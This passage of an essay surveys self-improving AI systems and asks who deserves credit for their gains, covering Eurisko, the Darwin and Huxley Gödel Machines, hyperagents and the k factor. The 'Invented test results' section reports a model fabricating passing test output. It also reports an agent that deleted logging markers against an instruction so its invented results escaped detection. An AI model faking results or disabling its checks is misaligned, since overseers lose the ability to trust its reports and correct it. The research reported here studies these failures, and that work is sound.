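Some of this improvement was easy to find, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent. One of the most productive changes swapped the command that overwrote a whole file for one that replaces a single piece of text and fails if that text appears more than once. Other agents in the archive tried to make editing more precise in other ways, such as by line number, with different results. The evolved agents also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. When this line of research moved on to hyperagents, the researchers gave the starting agent the text-replacement command.

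To test which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never modified others. This version improved early on, but its gains soon slowed. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both on each benchmark.

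The best agents matched or beat the open-source, human-designed agents that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, but they did not match the best closed-source systems of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that simpler scaffolds are now enough on current coding benchmarks because language models have improved. A tool that a self-editing agent takes two weeks to find may therefore be unnecessary once the agent runs on a newer model.

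### Invented test results

The same project produced two failures that are easy to confuse. The first came from the underlying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out what looked like a command and its results without running anything when its context became very long. In one case, although it had run no tests, it wrote that six tests of a database tool had passed in 0.001 seconds, explained what each had verified, and wrote that the bug was fixed.

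The researchers then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to remove this behaviour. They had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a log. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, where 2 meant it had invented nothing and had used real tools every time.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as detecting invented tool use and deleting it from the output. The second failure was an agent that reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had changed the logging code to remove the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so it could keep inventing results without the check detecting them.

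Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough to prevent gaming, because the agents could still edit the code that wrote the log. The evidence the evaluator relied on was outside the fixed layer, as in the earlier example of a memory module that marks its own notes as useful.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

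The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption is often wrong. An agent with a lower score can produce much better descendants than one with a high score. In their experiments, the scores that earlier methods used to choose parents correlated only weakly with long-term improvement.

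They propose a measure called clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, a term they borrow from the biologist Julian Huxley. In simplified notation, an agent's CMP is

$$CMP(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the search ends and $U$ is performance on the tasks. It is the score one can expect from the best agent the line will eventually contain. This makes precise the last of the five meanings of improvement given earlier, a greater capacity for later improvements.

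The true CMP is unknown while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the total number of tests that an agent and its descendants have passed so far by the total number they have taken.

| | Own result | Two children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60, 16 of 60 | 66 of 180 (37%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60, 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

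A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade and picks the clade with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades that have taken fewer tests, so an uncertain clade still has a chance of being picked. They vary less as the budget runs out, so the system explores less towards the end.

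The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a fixed batch of tests, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row keeps using up test runs. After every task, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one. It creates a new one only when $N^\alpha$ is at least as large as the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a search with ten agents would need a total of 100 tests before adding an eleventh.

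At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest low-end estimate of its true success rate, which isn't always the agent with the highest score. Suppose one agent passed 4 of 5 tests and another passed 70 of 100. The 5th-percentile estimate of the true rate is 42% for the first and about 62% for the second, so the system chooses the second. This reduces the chance of picking an agent that scored well by luck.

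Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof's assumptions suit a benchmark better than an assistant in use. It assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, every test can be repeated under the same conditions, proofs use none of the budget, and each self-modification uses one unit of it. The assistant with its memory module earns reward continuously and has one user, whose history can't be reset. The estimate of CMP also differs from the true value because it averages over a clade instead of predicting the clade's best member. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate can only use its own score.

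The method found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system called SICA on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, and it used 2.38 times less processor time on SWE-bench. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after using 45% of its budget, so it is a weak baseline on that benchmark. An agent developed with GPT-5 mini and then run on GPT-5 matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of tasks. Wang and colleagues call this "human-level" performance, but the comparison is with coding agents that humans designed, not with human programmers.

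### Hyperagents and the editable improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a step written by the researchers turns test logs into instructions for the next edit, and no agent can change that step. The system can still get better at improving itself because editing its own code is a coding task. This doesn't work for other kinds of task, such as writing poetry, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

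Zhang and colleagues designed hyperagents to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including itself. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of the code, the past test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system otherwise keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and general loop.

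Hyperagents showed no advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues call the gains comparable, which is a fair result for a method not tailored to coding.

They then ran the system on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions only for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The figures are medians over five runs on tasks the search didn't use.

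| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

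The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. An agent that accepted 99% of the papers got 49% right, so it is better to say that hyperagents improved from roughly chance to 71% and also learned to format their answers. The comparisons with the versions that had a frozen meta agent or no archive are statistically significant, but they also partly measure which systems solved the format problem.

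The comparison with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this difficulty, and there the hyperagents' advantage is not statistically significant. In the robot task, however, hyperagents nearly always found reward functions that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system often found ones that only made it stand tall. Overall, an editable meta agent seems to have done about as well as researchers who customised the improvement step for each task.

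### The memory that hyperagents built

Some of the changes that hyperagents made to their own meta agents resemble those one would want from the assistant's memory module. Without being told to keep a memory, the agents wrote a simple one that stored notes under a name and a date, and they consulted it before later edits. They also wrote a tracker that recorded every generation's score and compared the average of the last five generations with that of the previous five.

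The notes contained diagnoses as well as scores. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate. The note included a proposal to combine the two. According to another, the previous change had overcorrected, so generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit set explicit grounds for rejection and made rejection the default in borderline cases.

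Other agents added a check for one-sided answers. When one agent accepted 99% of papers, the check detected the imbalance, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction. Some agents also planned around their remaining budget, making large changes early in a run and small refinements near the end.

All of this resembles the log of failed queries discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues credit the memory and the tracker with much of the meta agents' improvement, but they base this on reading the code and notes. They didn't remove the memory alone to see how much worse the agents performed.

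### Did the meta agent really get better at improving agents?

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents developed on paper review and robot reward tasks on a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent for 50 rounds, so it could improve the task agent but not itself. They then measured the gain from the first task agent to the best one, which they call improvement@50.

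| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all the benefit. This result is the strongest evidence in the work because it separates skill at the tasks from skill at producing better agents. It is also the kind of result that Koch's transfer test requires. The same experiment with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain, so their earlier success had depended on the customised instructions.

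Two details limit the result. Every version again started at 0.0 because of the output format, so a gain of 0.63 combines learning to give a valid grade with learning to give a good one. Carrying over only the task agent also sometimes helped a great deal, since the confidence interval for that condition runs from 0.0 to 0.560.

A longer experiment suggests that the transferred skill saves time more than it improves final performance. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Hyperagents also improved a published, human-designed grader, raising its accuracy on the full set of solutions from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly by making more use of the intermediate grades.

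### The limits of the result

Zhang and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be the reason, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations, such as the limits of the frozen language models.

The parent-selection rule was also fixed in the main experiments. In a separate trial, the researchers started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the rule. In every run, the agents reinvented a well-known method that gives extra weight to little-tried options. The average score on the two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' rules, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. The agents' rules did not outscore the researchers' rule, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

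The comparisons give each method the same number of rounds, but an evolved agent may call the language model many more times per round than a simple one. Part of what looks like a better method of improvement could therefore come from using more computing. The paper review scores are also uncertain because they measure agreement with past decisions, some of which the language model may have seen in training.

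### Newer ways to guide the search

Several projects from 2026 try to get more out of each round of self-editing. Most self-editing agents choose their next change after looking at one failed attempt at one task. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), this makes it hard to tell which parts of the design caused the failure, so its system uses controlled comparisons instead. The supporting theory treats an agent as a list of yes-or-no features, counts how many still differ from an ideal design, and assumes that the features' effects add up. The interactions that *Beneath the Surface* measured in evolved agents suggest that this assumption is often only approximately true.

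*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which adds an agent that reviews each piece of work before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent. This gives the search earlier feedback, but part of the measure changes along with the coding agent it measures. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) discusses Dream-RSI, which leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves only the exploration policy. It tests new policies by replaying records of past discoveries.

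Some of these systems do not keep a broad archive to explore from. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as a loop in which the best agent so far always edits the next version. Gödel Agent patches its own code while running, including the part that decides what to patch.

### Searches over memory designs

Coding agents change whole scaffolds, whereas *MemEvolve*, described earlier, searches only over memory designs, within its plan of four operations. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) gives the search more freedom. A meta agent writes each memory design as a program, so it can change how the store is organised and how the agent reads and updates it. The paper reports that the discovered designs helped agents learn from experience better than human-designed memories did.

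*MemSkill* (2026) treats each way of extracting or revising a memory as a skill, and trains a controller to choose among them. A language model then reviews cases in which the chosen skills produced wrong or incomplete memories, and rewrites the skills or adds new ones. If the assistant's notes about cancelled trips kept misleading the planner, for example, the language model might write a new skill for marking a plan as cancelled.

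These systems are closest in subject to the memory module, and they have the advantage of evaluating a memory by what the agent achieves with it. But they all tune the memory from outside, so the memory doesn't modify itself.

### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes a language model's weights. Given a new passage, the model writes material for its own training, such as a list of the passage's implications. The system trains a copy of the model on this material, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write that kind of material in future. In a second type of task, the model also chooses some training settings, such as the learning rate.

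The model remembered more from a passage after training on material it wrote itself than after training on the passage alone, but when it learned many passages in a row, it tended to forget the earlier ones. The method also requires questions with known answers to test which training material worked, and users don't usually supply these with the text they send an assistant.

SEAL leaves the formula that adjusts the model's weights as the researchers wrote it, but by Koch's test it changes how the model learns. A model that has learned to write better training material will learn more from passages it has never seen. The assistant's memory module would similarly change how it learns if it kept its update formula but got better at choosing which experiences to feed into it.

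### Learning rules discovered by machine

Self-play systems such as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go using fixed learning algorithms designed by people. Researchers have long tried to make machines learn the algorithm itself. Ren and colleagues trace one line of this work to 1991, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that a network's learning rule could have adjustable parameters of its own.

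In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues ran a large-scale search for a learning rule, using one neural network as the rule for many others. The network takes in an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produces the targets towards which the agent should adjust. An outer process trains the rule so that agents that learn by it earn more reward. The rule discovered on Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games, and also worked in environments that the search hadn't used.

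An agent that learns by this rule can't alter it, so the rule is tuned from outside. Metz and colleagues came nearer to self-modification in 2021. Zhang and colleagues note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that Metz's team trained an optimiser (a program that adjusts a network's weights) in a self-referential way, with a population of competing versions to keep the process on course. Here too, a procedure that the optimiser doesn't control selects among the versions.

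### The systems compared

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | How a change survives | Main gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Model, tests, parent selection, and the step that writes instructions | The new agent can still edit code; high scorers become parents more often | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Model, tests and search method | The scores of a whole clade decide how often the agent becomes a parent | Better coding agents for less computing |
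| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Model, tests and, in the main runs, parent selection | The new agent runs; high scorers become parents more often | A meta agent that raised scores in a new field by 0.62 |
| Memory-design searches | How memory stores, retrieves and updates | The outer search and its tests | Agents that use the design do better at their tasks | Better results than with human-designed memories |
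| SEAL | The model's weights, through training data it writes | The weight-update formula and the reward | Reinforcement learning favours data that improved the answers | More facts remembered than from the text alone |
| Discovered learning rules | The rule that trains other agents | The outer training process and the choice of tasks | Agents trained by the rule earn more reward | Better play on Atari than with human-designed rules |

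Each system in the table could try a change many times on tasks with a known score and discard the failures without harming anyone. The coding agents and hyperagents used the rewritten version to make the next change, but they rewrote a whole scaffold, not one module to which other modules were adapting. The memory searches and discovered rules changed one component, but something outside that component did the rewriting. The assistant's memory module would have to be a single component that rewrites itself while a user depends on it, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

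## Do the system's own changes or its developers' contribute more?

The systems in the table above all started from models, scaffolds or training procedures that people had built, so their scores alone don't show how much of the progress was their own. A system's share of improvement is the part of its progress that comes from its own changes rather than its developers'. Few researchers have tried to estimate it, but Douglas Lenat did in the early 1980s, after he let a program called Eurisko rewrite its own rules.

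### Rules that change rules

Eurisko followed AM, a program in which Lenat applied a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) to about 100 simple mathematical concepts. AM altered short pieces of Lisp code and checked whether the results were interesting. It rediscovered arithmetic, but its progress didn't last. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say this was because AM couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore made heuristics one more subject for Eurisko to explore.

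Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, including one for the concept's worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It stored heuristics in the same form, so a heuristic that could generalise a mathematical concept could also generalise another heuristic.

For example, one of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. Eurisko used it on another heuristic, H12, which applied only when several conditions were all met, and made a version that needed only one of them. The new version's condition was met much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tried these out cautiously, recorded how they performed, and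 eventually kept two. Later changes to heuristics had to satisfy the new ones, so Eurisko had altered part of its own learning rule.

Self-modification worked less well in other parts of the program. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control code in an editable form so that the program could improve it, but every such edit caused bugs. Eurisko also learned that one Lisp test for equality was faster than another and began substituting it in its own code. A few substitutions helped, but most introduced errors because the faster test sometimes gives a different answer.

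The worth scores also had a weakness. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Anyone who used the worth scores to decide which rules had caused the progress would have credited H59 with other rules' work. The rules could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat then moved a small part of the program into a fixed layer that they couldn't edit.

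### Two tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of ships, following more than 100 pages of rules, and the fleet designs usually decide the battles. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, which was close to what most players would bring and to what the game's designers had calculated to be best.

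Eurisko altered the fleet, at first randomly, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided its next alterations. Johnson, a journalist who wrote about the program, describes this as natural selection. After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, an enemy with 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's and lost 5, which left 81 ships against 15. The enemy lost its remaining ships within a few more exchanges.

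The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features the fleet had exploited. Eurisko designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again in 1982.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat didn't expect such tricks to be of much use to a real navy.

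The second tournament is the best evidence that this involved self-improvement and wasn't mainly a search for good fleets, because some of what Eurisko had learned still worked under the new rules. In 1981 it had produced the heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one. In 1982 this heuristic quickly led it to a ship with almost no defence, which played a key part in the new fleet. But Lenat didn't also run Eurisko without the 1981 heuristics, so it isn't clear how much time they saved.

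### Lenat's division of the credit

Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, or roughly 100 times in all. He deleted heuristics that he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important. Lenat identified the rest as important and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

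He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures. If neither could have won alone, the whole victory depended on each of them, and the Shapley value would split the credit equally. The 60/40 division is therefore best understood as an experienced person's judgement of how much of the work each did.

It also seems to leave out work that Lenat did before the game. His first attempts to make heuristics modify one another failed for years because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, some more than a page long, and almost any edit broke them. He and his colleagues gradually split the blocks into many small slots, each for a specific purpose, such as printing a result at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko later defined new kinds of slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics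 it found. But it could do this only after people had found a form in which its changes usually made sense.

Experts also redirected Eurisko. When it began designing three-dimensional computer chips, it worked with the movement of charges through materials. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that this was too detailed, and the team switched to the paths that current could take. Eurisko soon found a compact device that performs two logical operations at once.

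### Why Eurisko stopped

In mathematics, Eurisko evaluated about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them as interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat was still optimistic in 1983 and looked forward to a third tournament. Four years later, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a larger fire.

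Other researchers had little chance to find out what had gone wrong. Eurisko's code did not become public until after Lenat died in 2023, according to a wiki article edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox. Lenat also published no record of how Eurisko's rate of discovery changed over time, so each explanation of the stall relies heavily on his own account.

Lenat came to believe that Eurisko was limited by its lack of everyday knowledge, such as that water flows downhill. A program learns by connecting new things to things it already knows, so one that starts with very little learns slowly. He thought Eurisko's methods were probably adequate. He had expected the limit to be computing time or, as he had hoped, the need for new representations.

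He had already started a project to supply this knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned a huge collection of facts and heuristics that people would enter by hand over ten years. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported about half a million entries and expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He predicted that by then it would be cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own. He jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994, but the change had not happened by then.

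Yudkowsky (2008) gives a different explanation in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He defines an insight as knowledge, such as calculus, that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. He contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to any number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special rules that general addition would give them no advantage, so they never evolve it.

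The assistant's memory module might similarly learn to delete train times after a journey, then restaurant bookings after a meal. With the insight that a note about an event usually loses its value when the event is over, the module could also handle types of note it had never seen. Yudkowsky thinks Eurisko stalled because it lacked knowledge of this kind. Its changes were either blind or came from simple rules, and both were too slow for exploring such a large space of possible heuristics.

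Yet Eurisko had small insights. Its preference for nearly extreme designs applied to a wide range of ships and worked under two sets of rules. In a simulation of biological evolution, random mutations led to almost no progress, but progress was rapid when Eurisko's heuristics chose the mutations. So the explanation must be that its insights were too narrow or too few. That is hard to test without a way to measure how general a heuristic is before seeing how far the program gets.

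A third view is that every rule, and every rule for making rules, leads to a limited supply of easy discoveries, and that Eurisko used up its supply. One critic raised this with Yudkowsky as an objection to his account of human insight as well. The view fits the mathematical results, since mathematicians had already explored the area thoroughly. But human science has continued for centuries, so either people keep finding new rules or their supply of easy discoveries is much larger. If people keep finding new rules, we would still need to know why Eurisko couldn't.

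These explanations lead to different predictions about what would have revived the program. If Lenat was right, a copy of Eurisko with the same heuristics and far more everyday knowledge should have kept making discoveries. If Yudkowsky was right, extra facts would have helped little without a better grasp of what makes a heuristic good. On the third view, either addition would have led to a burst of discoveries and then another stall. Cyc did not quite test these predictions, because Lenat never reported connecting its knowledge to Eurisko and rerunning the old program.

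Language models have since given self-editing agents much more general knowledge than Eurisko had. Hyperagents still levelled off, which suggests that knowledge alone is not enough to sustain improvement, unless their fixed tasks and tests held them back.

### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky uses the multiplication factor, $k$, from nuclear physics to describe whether self-improvement sustains itself. In a nuclear pile, a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and $k$ is the average number of further splits each split causes. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the first pile in stages. At each early stage, the radiation rose and then levelled off because $k$ was below 1. At the last stage, $k$ reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

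For a self-improving system, $k$ is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. If $k$ stays the same and is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

improvements, including itself. At a $k$ of 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

Yudkowsky illustrates a low $k$ with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. When it is run on its own code, it becomes faster, but usually it would produce exactly the same result if run again. An exception is a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried everything. Suppose its first pass makes it 20% faster. It can then do 20% more work in the same time, and if the gain is proportional to the work, the second pass makes it 24% faster than the original. The third gives 24.8%. The final gain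 $x$ has to satisfy

$$x = 0.2(1+x)$$

so the process stops at 25%. The successive gains are 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points. Each is a fifth of the one before, so $k$ is 0.2.

### Does a low factor mean that developers do most of the work?

Yudkowsky says something similar about better tools for programmers. A computer mouse might make people slightly better at designing computers, but it doesn't design better mice by itself. He concludes that $k$ is below 1 and that progress still takes much human labour. This suggests a simple argument that developers must supply most of the progress in self-modifying modules while $k$ is below 1, because every chain of improvements dies out and developers have to start the next one.

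The last step doesn't follow. If developers start every chain of improvements, the system makes all the later ones, and all the improvements are equally valuable, then the developers' share is $1-k$ and the system's is $k$.

| $k$ | Improvements per chain | Made by developers | Made by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 99% |

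Developers make most of the improvements only when $k$ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the system makes most of them, but its progress still depends on developers. A system with a $k$ of 0.9 makes nine out of every ten improvements, yet its progress would soon end if its developers stopped working on it.

The table also depends on improvements being countable. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a problem, because a system can't apply the same software improvement to the same code repeatedly, and discoveries have no common unit. Suppose each change to the memory module leads to two more, each worth a quarter as much. If we count changes, $k$ is 2 and their number grows without limit. But $k$ is only 0.5 if we count the correct answers they add. If the first change adds 20 correct answers per 1,000 queries, the next two add 10 in total, the four after that add 5, and the whole chain never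 adds more than 40.

The value of $k$ can also change over time. The first improvements are usually the easiest to find, so $k$ could start above 1 and then fall. A few months of good progress would then be weak evidence that it will continue.

### When improvements cross between modules

A system made of modules has no single $k$ that a developer could find by testing each module alone. Suppose that an improvement to the assistant's memory never leads directly to another improvement in memory, but leads on average to 1.5 improvements in the planner, which now has better notes to work with. Each improvement in the planner leads to 0.8 improvements in memory, because the planner's queries reveal what memory is missing. Tested alone, each module has a $k$ of 0. Together, one improvement to memory leads to

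$$1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$$

further improvements to memory, so the chain grows. If developers froze the planner, it would stop at once.

The reverse can also happen. The memory module might have a $k$ of 0.9 when its developers measure it by recall, but if the planner doesn't use most of the extra notes, the user benefits very little. An estimate of $k$ for the whole assistant has to use the assistant's own results.

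### Human work that raises the factor

Developers can also change $k$. When Lenat's team broke Eurisko's heuristics into small pieces, the program's edits produced useful heuristics much more often. This was like rebuilding the nuclear pile so that each neutron caused more fissions, rather than only adding neutrons.

Suppose the assistant's developers make 100 improvements a year and $k$ is 0.5. The assistant adds another 100, for a total of 200. The developers then give the memory module a better format for its own rules, which raises $k$ to 0.8. With the same 100 human improvements a year, the total rises to 500, of which the assistant makes 400. The assistant's share, counted by author, has risen from 50% to 80%, even though all 300 extra improvements depended on one human change.

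By the same calculation, if the memory module had found the better format itself, it would be responsible for the extra 300. Eurisko did a little of this when it defined new slots. A module's share of improvement therefore depends partly on whether the module or its developers make the rare changes that raise $k$, but a simple count gives those changes the same weight as any other.

### Hanson's reply

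The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that a few insights into intelligence will matter as much as Yudkowsky expects. He argues that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across an economy. Most people who make a better tool rely on thousands of other people's improvements, and their tool then helps others. Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count as recursive, when so many inventions have made others possible.

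Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had set the value of ordinary tools too low. Yudkowsky had guessed that computers make people about 10% better at various problems, and Hanson asked whether he believed this of a modern office worker compared with one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested only in gains that go back into making better tools. For example, a spreadsheet may save an accountant many hours, but few of those hours are spent designing better spreadsheets.

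Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky's $k$ describes a loop inside one mind or project, while Hanson's describes the whole economy, where a saving in accounting can eventually pay for better computers. An AI system could have a low $k$ by itself and still belong to an economy in which improvements keep leading to more improvements.

They disagree more sharply about Eurisko. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and criticised Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc without saying what was wrong with the theory behind it. If competence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, as Lenat thought, no single discovery by a module is likely to change its prospects much. Yudkowsky thinks a system needs something that generates such knowledge, and that people can't supply the knowledge piece by piece.

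Eurisko's record partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The winning fleets depended on many small tricks specific to the game, as Hanson would expect, but one general heuristic remained useful when the rules changed. The most important step seems to have been the new representation of heuristics, which made many kinds of later changes easier. That step fits Yudkowsky's definition of an insight, but it came from people, who took six years to work it out.

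Hanson's view also means that the main contributors may be neither the system nor its developers. The team that builds the assistant may not have made the language model its planner uses or the chips it runs on. If a new model made elsewhere doubles the planner's success rate, neither the memory module nor the team is responsible for most of the gain.

### Written, led and caused

Saying that the system or its developers contributed more could mean that they wrote the changes, led the work, or were necessary for the progress. For Eurisko's fleets, the answer depends on which meaning is used.

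| Question | Answer for the Traveller fleets |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the innovative designs? | Eurisko |
| Who led the work? | Eurisko chose most of the steps, but Lenat chose the game and pruned the heuristics |
| Who caused the win? | Both, since neither could have won alone |

The share of code or designs that a system has written is the easiest of these to measure, but it counts a trivial edit the same as an important one. A memory module could also write every line of its new learning rule while following a developer's plan. The share of work that a system leads answers the question more directly, but someone has to decide what counts as leading. If the module proposes ten changes and a developer picks one, either could count as the leader.

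Researchers have to compare results with and without each contribution to find out what caused the progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on SWE-bench allow a small comparison like this, because its researchers tested two language models in both the original and evolved scaffolds.

| | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

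Human developers at another organisation built the model, and the system itself changed the scaffold. Together the two changes raised the score by 39.5 points. The scaffold added 30 points with the old model and 40.5 with the new one, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 35.25, and the new model's is 4.25. By this measure, the system's own changes account for nearly 90% of the gain.

However, this result depends heavily on the starting point. The original scaffold was very simple, so it left a lot of room for improvement, whereas the old model was already capable. If the comparison had started with no language model, the starting score would have been zero and the model would have received much more credit.

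The experiments with hyperagents allow a rough estimate of $k$ too. In the robot task, hyperagents raised the median score by 0.312. When the original meta agent made every edit, so that improvements to the improver had no effect, the gain was 0.153. If we treat the second figure as the gain without feedback, then

$$1-k \approx \frac{0.153}{0.312} \approx 0.49$$

and $k$ is about 0.5. Each figure is a median of only five runs, and $k$ must have fallen as the scores levelled off. The estimate also says nothing about the people who chose the task, wrote the tests and trained the model. With those parts fixed, about half of the gain came from letting the improver change itself.

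## Can developers stay in charge of changes they do not understand?

The hyperagents wrote all their own edits, but the researchers still controlled the tests and could have stopped the search at any time. The agents contributed a large share of the improvement without gaining authority over changes, which is the power to set the measure of improvement and to refuse or reverse any change, no matter who proposed it.

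Developers can also do most of the work without having authority. Suppose they write nine out of ten changes to the assistant's memory module, but the module runs the acceptance rule and can edit that rule. The module then controls which changes are kept. Developers who write nothing for years remain in charge if they can still refuse or undo whatever the module writes.

Developers can still reject a new learning rule they don't understand, but to do this well, they need some basis for deciding when to.

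### The breeder argument

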